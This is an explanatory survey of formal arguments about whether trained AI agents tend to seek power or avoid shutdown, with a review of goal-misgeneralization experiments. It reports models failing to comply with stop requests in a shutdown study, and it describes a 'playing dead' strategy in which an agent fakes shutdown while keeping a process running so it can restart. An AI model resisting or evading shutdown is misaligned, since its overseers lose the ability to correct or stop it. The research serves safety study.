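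The theorem doesn't apply to a process that behaves the same way whatever its setting, such as Turner and Tadepalli's example of an agent that always walks into the ghost. We can't predict its behaviour by counting settings. Such a process isn't necessarily safe, because it could just as well seize power every time.

In real training, changing the reward could sometimes fail to change what the agent learns. In one of Turner's examples, an agent has a trillion possible actions, of which two lead to chocolate and the rest lead to candy or a hug. With a limited number of trials, a simple learning algorithm will almost certainly never find the chocolate, so raising the reward for chocolate makes no difference. If outcomes that require power are as hard to find as the chocolate, training will favour outcomes that don't require it, even when most reward settings would make power useful.

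Imitation is a more practical case. A network that learns by copying people has no reward setting to swap, and it tends to do what those people did. Pretraining is a form of imitation, so the theorem applies more directly to the reinforcement learning that follows.

Researchers could measure how retargetable a training method is by using it on many versions of a reward in a simulation. Turner has suggested doing something like this in Minecraft, a game with a very large map, by rewarding agents for reaching different areas. Less capable methods would produce agents that wander near the start. With better methods, agents might learn to tame a horse or use the game's shortcuts, since these help them reach most areas. But if developers only rewarded areas within a short walk, agents would have much less reason to learn these skills, however large the map was. The experiment would show whether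 better training is more retargetable, but predicting what a company's agents will do would also require knowing which rewards the company uses.

### Turner's later view

Turner now regrets the thousands of hours spent on the power-seeking theorems and has sometimes thought about retracting one or both papers, mainly because they encourage readers to treat the reward function as the trained agent's goal. Turner thinks the 2021 paper has this problem to a much greater degree than the 2022 paper, which also considers learned policies and decision rules other than optimal choice.

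Despite the later joke about irrelevant counting arguments, Turner still considers the theorems informative about agents that care about things, in the sense of choosing actions according to how many diamonds or paperclips will result. Turner has also said that the theorems are better understood as results about the goals a system uses internally when it plans than about the best policy for a training reward. On this reading, they support the claim that power is useful for many goals, but don't show which goals training will produce.

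A language model that plans towards whatever goal its prompt contains may fit this reading quite well, because a user can retarget it by writing a different prompt. If most rearrangements of the prompt's goal would give the model a reason to keep its options open, that could matter even if training gave the model no lasting goals of its own. Users don't write prompts at random either, but some will ask for large projects that require money, computers and time. Turner's 2024 list of worries about AI began with people building agents out of AI models and instructing them to carry out large-scale projects.

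## How uneven the probabilities must be to reverse the result

People give AI systems some goals far more often than others, and training adds biases of its own. A count of goals or rewards can still predict power-seeking if these differences in probability are small compared with the count. The theorems in Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper hold for any probability distribution over reward functions, however uneven, but they prove less about an uneven distribution than that suggests.

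### A vote among distributions

Suppose the office program can end its day by shutting down, continuing to sort invoices, or continuing to compute digits of pi, and it does whichever it values most. Suppose also that training has a 90 per cent chance of making it value shutdown most, and a 5 per cent chance for each of the other two options.

Swapping the probabilities between endings gives three versions of this distribution, with the 90 per cent on shutdown, on invoices or on pi. In two of them, the program stays on with a probability of 95 per cent. So most versions favour staying on, but training produced the one in which the program stays on only 10 per cent of the time.

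Turner and colleagues' result has the same form. They consider choices in which one action leaves open a copy of every option that the other leaves open, and perhaps more. They prove that, for any distribution over rewards, at least as many of its rearranged versions make the first action more likely to be optimal as make the second more likely. They compare this to a vote among the versions, and acknowledge in a footnote that the vote counts every version equally although some may be more likely in practice. They also say that the vote doesn't account for designers usually trying to specify a good reward, but that it may still be hard to find a version that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

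The vote settles the probability if we draw every state's value independently from the same distribution. Swapping states then leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so there is only one version, and the vote's result must hold for it. For other distributions, we need to know which version training produces.

### Adding probabilities to the count

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetable processes matches each setting that doesn't lead to power-seeking with n rearranged copies that do, and no copy is matched with more than one original. If we treat the agent's goal as the setting, we can turn this into a statement about probability by adding one assumption.

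Suppose training makes each copy at least c times as probable as its original. If an original goal has probability P, its n copies together have a probability of at least n × c × P. Adding this up over all the originals, without counting any copy twice, gives

P(power-seeking) ≥ n × c × P(not power-seeking).

If every goal either favours power-seeking or doesn't, the probability of power-seeking is at least nc/(1 + nc). With 99 copies of each original, the results are:

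| c | n × c | Minimum probability of power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | about 1% |

The last row gives a minimum, so it doesn't show that power-seeking is rare. The true probability could be anywhere above that minimum, because some goals that favour power may not be copies of anything and because c depends only on the least probable copy. If 98 of the 99 copies are exactly as probable as the original and the last is a ten-thousandth as probable, c is 0.0001 and the minimum is about 1 per cent, even though the copies alone make power-seeking about 99 per cent likely.

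We get a better bound by replacing c with the average ratio of a copy's probability to its original's, weighted by the original's probability. For power-seeking to be less likely than not, this average has to be below 1/n. With 99 copies, training would have to make copies less than 1/99 as probable as their originals on average. Even then, power-seeking might still be more likely than not if goals outside the matching also favour power.

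The same formula gives the earlier figures of 20 per cent for the urn, where n was 4 and c was 1/16, and 97 per cent for goals weighted by simplicity, where n was 1,024 and c was 1/32.

A large n means little without c. If we split every goal that favours power into a hundred finer ones, we multiply n by a hundred and divide c by a hundred, so the bound doesn't change.

Weighting goals by simplicity can have a similar effect. We can describe a copy by describing the original and then saying which swap to make. Picking one of 1,024 swaps takes 10 bits, and the instructions for making it take another b bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, so c is 2^−(10+b) and n × c is 2^−b. With a million swaps, picking one takes about 20 bits, and n × c is still about 2^−b. Some copies will have shorter descriptions, so this is again only a minimum. But under this weighting, having more copies doesn't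 by itself make power-seeking more likely.

### Could training have produced the other versions?

Thorstad argues that the rearranged goals may never have been real possibilities for a trained agent. He uses a small environment from the 2021 paper, in which an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. The environment has eight states, and he supposes the agent values them at (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), where the first number is the value of being shut down. With these values, the agent shuts down. Swapping the 3 with the last 1 gives (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3), and the agent goes right. Swapping the 3 with the first 2 gives (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1), and the agent goes left.

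There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight numbers. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, shutting down is the single best choice in 321 of them, or 19 per cent. So in most arrangements, staying on is at least as good as shutting down.

Thorstad replies that the other arrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. The model doesn't include training, so it can't show that an agent with the first set of values was lucky and that slightly different training would have given it a different set. That is the natural way to read the theorem as a warning, but Thorstad finds it implausible for an intelligent agent with reasonably good training.

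In terms of the bound, Thorstad is saying that c is very small. His example of the old lady also suggests that c shrinks as n grows. If adding more possible crimes barely changes his chance of becoming a criminal, each extra value system that favours crime must have very little probability.

The best reply is that c is an empirical quantity, and power-seeking is at least as likely as not as long as c stays above 1/n. Training could therefore favour good values and still be more likely to produce power-seeking. If there were a million ways to go wrong for each way to go right, and training made each wrong way a thousand times less likely than the right one, the odds would still be a thousand to one in favour of going wrong.

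How much training has to favour the right goals therefore depends on the environment. In Thorstad's example, 1,359 arrangements don't make shutdown the single best choice and 321 do. Training would make shutdown more likely than not if it made the average arrangement of the second kind more than about 4.2 times as probable as the average one of the first kind. That seems a modest requirement. A factor of a million seems harder to achieve, but training might achieve that too. Differences as large as the factor of 10^39 that Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated between the probabilities of functions could outweigh almost any difference in the number of arrangements, but they could just as easily favour power-seeking as prevent it.

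### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad also shows that adding harmless states can reverse the count. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two Dreamland states in one step but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that most arrangements of the agent's values favour entering Dreamland at least as much as the rooms. For example, suppose an agent has to settle in one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If we draw the states' values independently from the same distribution, shutdown is best 10 per cent of the time. If we replace shutdown with 991 Dreamland states, the best state is in Dreamland 99.1 per cent of the time.

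Someone who trusts the count could accept this result, but then developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland and letting them go there instead of shutting them down. That person could instead argue that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally, so entering Dreamland would differ little from shutting down. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it means we can't predict what an agent will do by counting the states it could reach.

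A defender of the count could say that outcomes in the outside world differ in ways that many agents would care about. A future full of paperclips differs from one full of hospitals much more than counting one sheep differs from counting another. This seems right, and it explains why Dreamland wouldn't tempt many real agents. But goals that value one imaginary sheep far above all the others are possible, so the defender has to assume that they are very improbable. If we judge those goals by their probability, we also have to ask how probable the goals that favour staying on are.

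### How strong is the bias when desires are random?

The biases can be small even without training. Gallow draws an agent's desires at random. No outcome is expected to be better than another, and how much the agent wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants the rest. He also lets the agent care about which act it performs, not only about what follows. In a one-off decision, a random agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

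With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over them, so it is less likely to be extremely high or low than the value of an act with one certain outcome. The more certain act is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. In an example with three acts, he gives their chances of being chosen as 38, 33 and 29 per cent. If training made the goals behind the least likely act about a third more probable, that act would be about as likely to be chosen as the most likely one.

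Gallow also proves that in a one-off choice among three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. None can therefore have more than a 50 per cent chance. With four acts, each has at least a 12.5 per cent chance.

The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, a and b, or change its desires and end up with a. Keeping its desires leaves two possible outcomes, while changing them leaves one. If we draw the values of all three independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two thirds of the time. Training would cancel this bias by doubling the probability of the goals that favour change, relative to the others.

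The third bias, towards having more choices later, can be much stronger. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. Waiting on the first day is best unless it wants the first prize most, so an agent with randomly drawn goals waits nine times in ten. Gallow finds this kind of bias both in agents that commit to a plan and in agents that predict what their future selves will choose.

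However, a bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that picks among whole plans is much more likely to play. Getting rid of humans might also leave an agent with fewer choices, because other agents create many of the decisions it has to make.

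Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

### When options differ in power

How well these results predict dangerous behaviour also depends on how power is defined. Turner and colleagues define it as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent could seek that ability in order to save the whales. An agent that tends to gain power in this sense does not necessarily tend to disempower humanity.

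An option that gives the agent more power isn't always optimal for more goals, either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between two places. From the first, it can reach two final states. From the second, it can reach the same two and a third, but getting to the first two this way takes longer. If we draw each state's value uniformly from between 0 and 1, the second place gives the agent more power by their measure, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But going there is optimal for only a third of goals, the ones that value the third state most.

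Tarsney proves more generally that even if we know an agent's goal is random in his sense, no ranking of all possible situations by power can always predict which of two situations the agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares agents that are easy to please with agents that are hard to please. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent must choose between two kinds of control. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the probability of each of the other nine at 1/9. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

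An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first kind of control, because it can rule out the bad outcome. The second kind gives it only an 11/12 chance of a good one. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second kind, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Either agent's goal could be drawn at random without favouring any particular outcome, so knowing that goals are drawn this way doesn't tell us which kind of control an agent will choose. We would also have to know how many outcomes tend to satisfy an agent.

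The difficulty mostly disappears if one option offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value can do better, whatever outcomes it prefers. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Changing the probabilities of different goals makes much less difference here, because such power is useful for almost all of them.

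But an agent may still have to take a risk to gain power. Suppose an agent rates its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and expects 0.6 if it leaves things as they are. If a successful bid for power would bring the best outcome and a failed one the worst, the agent will try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. An agent that already expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent. Tarsney notes that such risks are usual in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

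An agent might also dislike seeking power, regardless of what it could do with that power. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the two may roughly cancel out. Developers can try to make the aversion more likely by training their systems to accept correction and shutdown. If the training succeeds, the aversion could outweigh even a strong reason to seek power. Tarsney leaves open whether future AI agents will predictably have such values, and does not argue that their goals will be close to random.

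## Goals that fit the training data

Training at least rules out goals that would have made the agent act differently in training, whatever probabilities it gives to the others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that, under several simplifying assumptions, most of the remaining goals favour staying on when the agent could shut down in an unfamiliar situation.

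### The shutdown theorem

Krakovna and Kramar model the world as a finite set of states and a goal as a list of values, one for each state. The agent collects a state's value each time it enters that state. A value collected t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the agent's actions were optimal in all the states it visited during training. For example, if the coin in the game CoinRun was always at the end of the level during training, reaching the coin and reaching the end are both in the set.

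Suppose the agent enters a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, so it collects the value of the shutdown state once and nothing afterwards. Its other actions lead to other unvisited states. Some of these are recurrent, which means the agent can act so that it is certain to keep returning to them.

For each recurrent state s, the expected discounted visit count V measures how much those visits are worth:

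V = P(s₁ = s) + γP(s₂ = s) + γ²P(s₃ = s) + …

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in s after t steps, if it follows a plan for reaching s and returning to it. If γ is 0.5 and the agent can reach s in one step and stay there, V is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit.

Let x be the value of shutdown and y the value of the recurrent state. If we drop a factor of γ common to both options, shutting down is worth x, and going to the recurrent state and revisiting it is worth at least Vy, because no state has a negative value. If shutdown is optimal, x must be at least Vy, so when V is greater than 1, x is greater than y (unless both are zero).

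If we swap the two values, shutdown is worth only y, while revisiting the recurrent state is worth at least Vx, which is more. So the new goal favours staying on. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training behaviour as well as the old one did.

If n recurrent states have a V greater than 1, each compatible goal that favours shutdown gives us n compatible goals that don't. We never count one twice, because each swap moves the high value to a different state. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown.

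For example, suppose shutdown is worth 10, each of nine rooms is worth 4, and V is 2 for every room. Staying in a room is worth 4 × 2 = 8, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one room, staying in that room is worth 10 × 2 = 20 and shutting down is worth 4, so the agent stays. We can make this swap with any of the nine rooms, so the agent avoids shutdown in nine of the ten versions, counting the original.

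Krakovna and Kramar rearrange the values in the learned goal instead of the training reward, so their argument, unlike Turner and Tadepalli's argument about training, covers outcomes that never occur in training. But they show only that the agent avoids shutdown, and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this doesn't show that it seeks power. For example, an agent that keeps returning to an empty room also satisfies the theorem.

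### A uniform draw again

The theorem assumes that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it optimally. *The Veto Variable* notes that this replaces one idealisation with another, since the agent no longer has to be optimal for the training reward but still has to be optimal for some goal that fits its training. Turner doubts that real networks learn to maximise a discounted sum of values. Krakovna replies that an agent could have several goals and pursue different ones in different situations, as long as rearranging the values of unseen states still gave a goal compatible with its training. This may cover a mix of drives, but it doesn't obviously cover habits, which need not depend on the value of any outcome.

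Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. This assumption is the disputed step in the strict counting argument. It implies, as with the addition functions, that what the agent has not seen is unrelated to what it has seen.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) repeats his objection from the old lady case and adds a reason to think it applies to networks. Networks learn features such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal somebody's pet albino snake, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. A model could similarly learn to honour shutdown requests. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but the theorem provides no evidence of that.

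Thorstad's argument is convincing against the view that training draws goals uniformly at random, but learned features may still leave several goals compatible with the training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained with labels that are always correct. The agent could learn to give the correct answer or the answer a human engineer would give. Both are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code that the engineer would get wrong. Similarly, a program that has always shut down when asked might have learned to obey the request, or to obey anyone who can enforce it. Both rules carry over to new situations, so we would need to know which one training favours.

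Turner also objects that assuming a uniform draw leads to poor predictions. When researchers trained a network to find cheese that was always near the top right of a maze, it often headed for that corner in new mazes. Very few uniformly drawn goals would produce this behaviour. Krakovna agrees that we can't predict behaviour in such detail from the compatible set, but thinks we can still predict a tendency to seek power.

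That could be true even if the draw isn't uniform. With nine swaps, avoiding shutdown is at least as likely as not if the swapped goals are, on average, at least a ninth as probable as the originals. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, and it could easily be false for a network that carried over an aversion to disobeying people.

### Values, discounting and distance

If values must be zero or more, the agent never regards being switched on as worse than nothing. Suppose instead that shutdown is worth −2, a room is worth −3 and V is 2. Staying in the room is then worth −3 × 2 = −6, so shutdown is better. After the swap, shutdown is worth −3 and staying in the room is worth −2 × 2 = −4, so shutdown is still better and the proof fails.

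Discounting matters most for distant states. If a room takes ten steps to reach and the agent can then stay there, V is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9 but about 0.004 when γ is 0.5. Training on short tasks might produce agents that discount this heavily. However, if an agent can be sure of reaching a recurrent state in one step, V is greater than 1 however heavily it discounts.

The last assumption is that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Krakovna thinks this could be weakened. But the proof also seems to need the reverse assumption, which Krakovna and Kramar don't list, that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. If it could have walked to a room worth 10 but kept collecting 4s instead, a goal that values the room at 10 may not fit its behaviour. So the opportunities an agent passes up in training can rule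 out some of the goals that the theorem counts. This evidence is weaker if the agent might have thought its trainers would stop it.

### Language models and broad training data

Krakovna has said the result is about standard reinforcement learning and isn't meant to apply to language models. Whether its assumption about distance fits them depends on what we count as a state. If a state is all the text the model has seen in a conversation, nearly everything users write leads to a new state. But the text keeps growing, so the model never returns to an earlier state and there are no recurrent states to swap.

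If a state is instead a kind of situation, such as being asked to stop halfway through a task, states can recur. But training on a vast range of human writing, and then on many tasks, already covers most of the situations that users put a model in. The assumption is more plausible for situations that rarely arise in training, such as a real opportunity to take over important computer systems. The training text probably describes such situations, but developers have had little chance to reward or penalise a model's behaviour in them.

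*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven current models respond to requests to stop. The requests were inserted into recorded coding sessions, and the models had a way to check that the requests were genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded from real developers. With nine swaps, the theorem would give a failure rate of at least 90 per cent. The low rates don't refute the theorem, because these situations probably resemble the models' training, but they suggest that ordinary new tasks are not the kind of new situation it describes.

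But good behaviour didn't always carry over between similar tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9 per cent of the time on the first set and 11.7 per cent on the second. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking requests, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 on the second set rose from 0 to 23 per cent. The models' responses often expressed doubt about the request or a wish to finish the task, so failing to stop needn't mean that they valued staying on.

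### When safe shutdown carries over

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, start with an agent that does shut down, and ask how much its environment can change before it stops doing so. They first consider an agent that pursues a known goal almost perfectly. They define the distance between two states, s and s′, as

d(s, s′) = the maximum over actions a of [c₁|R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + c₂W(P(s, a), P′(s′, a))]

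R and R′ are the rewards in the two environments, and P and P′ give the probabilities of the next states. W measures how far probability must be moved to turn one set of probabilities into the other, given the distances between those next states. The weights c₁ and c₂ add up to 1. Two states are close if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

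Suppose that in one environment, every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so within N + 1 steps. The result holds only if no other state closely resembles shutdown.

They call their counterexample "playing dead". Suppose we replace shutdown with a nearly identical state in which the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of waking up at each step. The agent waits there for about 1,000 steps and then resumes its work. The environment has barely changed by their measure, but a near-optimal agent now never shuts down. An office program could do something similar by closing its window and leaving a small process running to restart it later.

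Their second case is a fixed network, such as a language model, and doesn't require anyone to know its goal. A state is now the network's internal numerical representation of its input, together with facts about the world that the network can't see. They prove that, for small enough changes, the probability that the network eventually shuts down falls by less than B times the size of the change, where

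B = [1/(1 − λ)] × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)] × (number of shutdown states).

The number λ is close to 1 if the network can run for a long time before it shuts down. With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, B is 10 × 11 = 110, so a change of size 0.0001, if small enough for the bound to apply, lowers the probability by less than 1.1 percentage points. With λ = 0.99, B is 10,100, and the bound for the same change is 101 percentage points, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 100.

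Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak to use. They measure the size of a change by multiplying the shift in representations by the number of states, which is enormous for a language model. More capable models are also better at telling testing from real use, which pushes their representations of the two further apart, though developers could at least measure this gap. The definition of safety is also lenient, since it counts an agent as safe even if it resists for a while or does harm before shutting down.

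These results are compatible with Krakovna and Kramar's because the two papers make different assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the new situation shares no states with training, and let the agent's values there be anything. Gunter and colleagues assume that the new environment closely matches the old one, and keep either the agent's goal or the network's weights fixed. The fixed-goal case therefore doesn't cover an agent that has learned the wrong goal. Much real use probably falls between no overlap with training and a close match.

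### Partial overlap

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study situations that partly overlap with training. They assume we know what an agent is trying to achieve, and that it has correctly learned the effects of its actions in training. We don't know how it thinks the world works elsewhere.

In one example, a medical AI has learned to choose between two treatments. Its developers want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the training patients had. The AI's behaviour in training is consistent with a belief that the first treatment is better for these patients by up to 0.4, or that the second is better by up to 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the developers can't tell which treatment it will choose. The range of possible beliefs is 1.2 wide. If 90 per cent of the training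 patients had had that blood pressure, the range would have been only 0.2 wide, and the developers could more likely have ruled out one of the treatments.

Uncertainty about the agent's goal makes prediction harder still, and more data of the same kind may not reduce it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Watching an agent do several tasks can rule out reward functions that fit its behaviour on one.

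*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method for estimating a probability distribution over the reward functions that would explain a language model's behaviour. The method assigns weights to features, so behaviour in one situation is evidence about other situations that share those features. This avoids the main fault of the uniform draw, but someone still has to choose the features and the initial probabilities.

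*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests using the whole set of compatible reward functions to bound the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. If values in unseen states can be anything, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, the set will usually include goals that favour shutdown and goals that don't, so the bound will be too loose to help. A tighter bound would require evidence about how networks generalise from training to new situations.

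## Which goals training has produced in experiments

Researchers have studied how goals generalise by setting up training that fits two or more goals, then testing which one the network pursues. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every version of the environment that the agent trains in. Ambiguous training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, but we can't tell from the definition whether it will.

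Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. An agent that skilfully heads for the wrong place has misgeneralized its goal, while one that gets stuck in a corner has only failed to generalize.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The first demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. All 100,000 computer-generated training levels had the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else in new levels, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

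Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of levels made agents go for it much more reliably. Counting possible rules would not have predicted this, because there are countless rules like "fetch the coin in these particular levels and run right in all others" that an agent could have learned. The agents mostly learned the simpler rule of going for the coin.

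"Run to the end" could mean moving right or going to the wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The network also had a second part, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. But the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference. So one training run produced two different proxies, which are things that correlated with reward in training and that a network may pursue instead of reward.

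Another learning method can favour a different goal. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, an agent trained on the same kind of levels, then kept learning in levels with moved coins, where it received no information about reward. It generalised to the intended goal.

Agents can also keep relying on a proxy despite some contrary evidence. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

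In the keys-and-chests game, an agent collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens with them. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

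The key-collecting game comes closest of these games to showing instrumental convergence, since keys are a resource. But the agent kept collecting keys when they were no longer useful. It seems to have acquired a drive to hoard them because they were scarce in training, not because of how many possible goals favour hoarding.

### Shields, trees and a bad guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) added several more cases. In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. When these agents played games of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Their training contained some evidence against this, since apples earned a reward and shields never did. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included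 periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on games of 200.

Another agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Further training eventually corrected its goal, and it started to leave enough trees standing. When Shah and colleagues stopped trees from growing back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not recover.

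A third agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and learned to do this by following a guide that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent could observe its penalties, but it had never needed to use them to judge a guide.

One of the cases involves a language model and no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities. In each example, the computer asked for the unknown values before giving the answer. When they then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" first.

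Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens. They also expect inductive bias to make one of the goals compatible with training much more likely than the others in practice, although researchers may not know in advance which one.

### How much contrary evidence does it take?

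Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how often training has to separate the intended goal from a proxy for the agent to learn the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward, and α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.

Ordinary training optimises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of the mix. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most α below the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, training that stops anywhere within ε of the best average may therefore stop at such an agent.

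A trained network can keep a goal outside Krakovna and Kramar's set of training-compatible goals if the mistakes the goal causes are rare enough.

In the experiments, a mouse moved through mazes. When the cheese was usually in a corner, ordinary training produced agents that went for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. The threshold was also about 10 per cent for a version of keys and chests. When the cheese was usually in a dish, separating the two in 1 per cent of levels was enough to stop agents from going for the dish. Together with the CoinRun result, this suggests that the share of levels in which the goal and the proxy must be separated varies a lot between tasks.

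Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried training methods based on regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. Suppose an agent that pursues the proxy has a regret of 0.8 on each distinguishing level, and 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing. Its average regret is 0.008, but an adversary that concentrates on those levels can raise the average to 0.8. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable will also score within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels.

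The adversaries used in practice are less thorough. Robust prioritized level replay stores levels where regret was high and trains on them again, so it can only use levels it has already encountered. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the corner task, all versions of both methods produced agents that avoided the proxy when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied the exact best score for every level, agents trained with ACCEL avoided the proxy in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

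Developers usually don't know the best possible score on a level, so the methods can use the highest score the agent has achieved on it instead. In keys and chests, however, the agent rarely scored high on distinguishing levels by chance. The estimates of regret were therefore misleading, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The same mix of levels can thus lead to different goals under different training methods, so developers have some control over which goals are likely. However, they must be able to train on levels that distinguish between the goals and give the correct reward there, which is much harder to do when the distinguishing situation is a real opportunity to seize power.

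### The same training with different seeds

If training drew goals evenly, repeating it would produce widely varying goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, they changed only the random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and training levels.

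Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from another of Langosco and colleagues' results. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. In a simplified version of the maze, most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents also strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most of the agents found their way through the maze equally well.

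The explanation is that the agents receive images as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid can also see a green line, while an agent that relies on the red grid mostly can't. With plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. Agents' preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they favoured the yellow gem over the red line.

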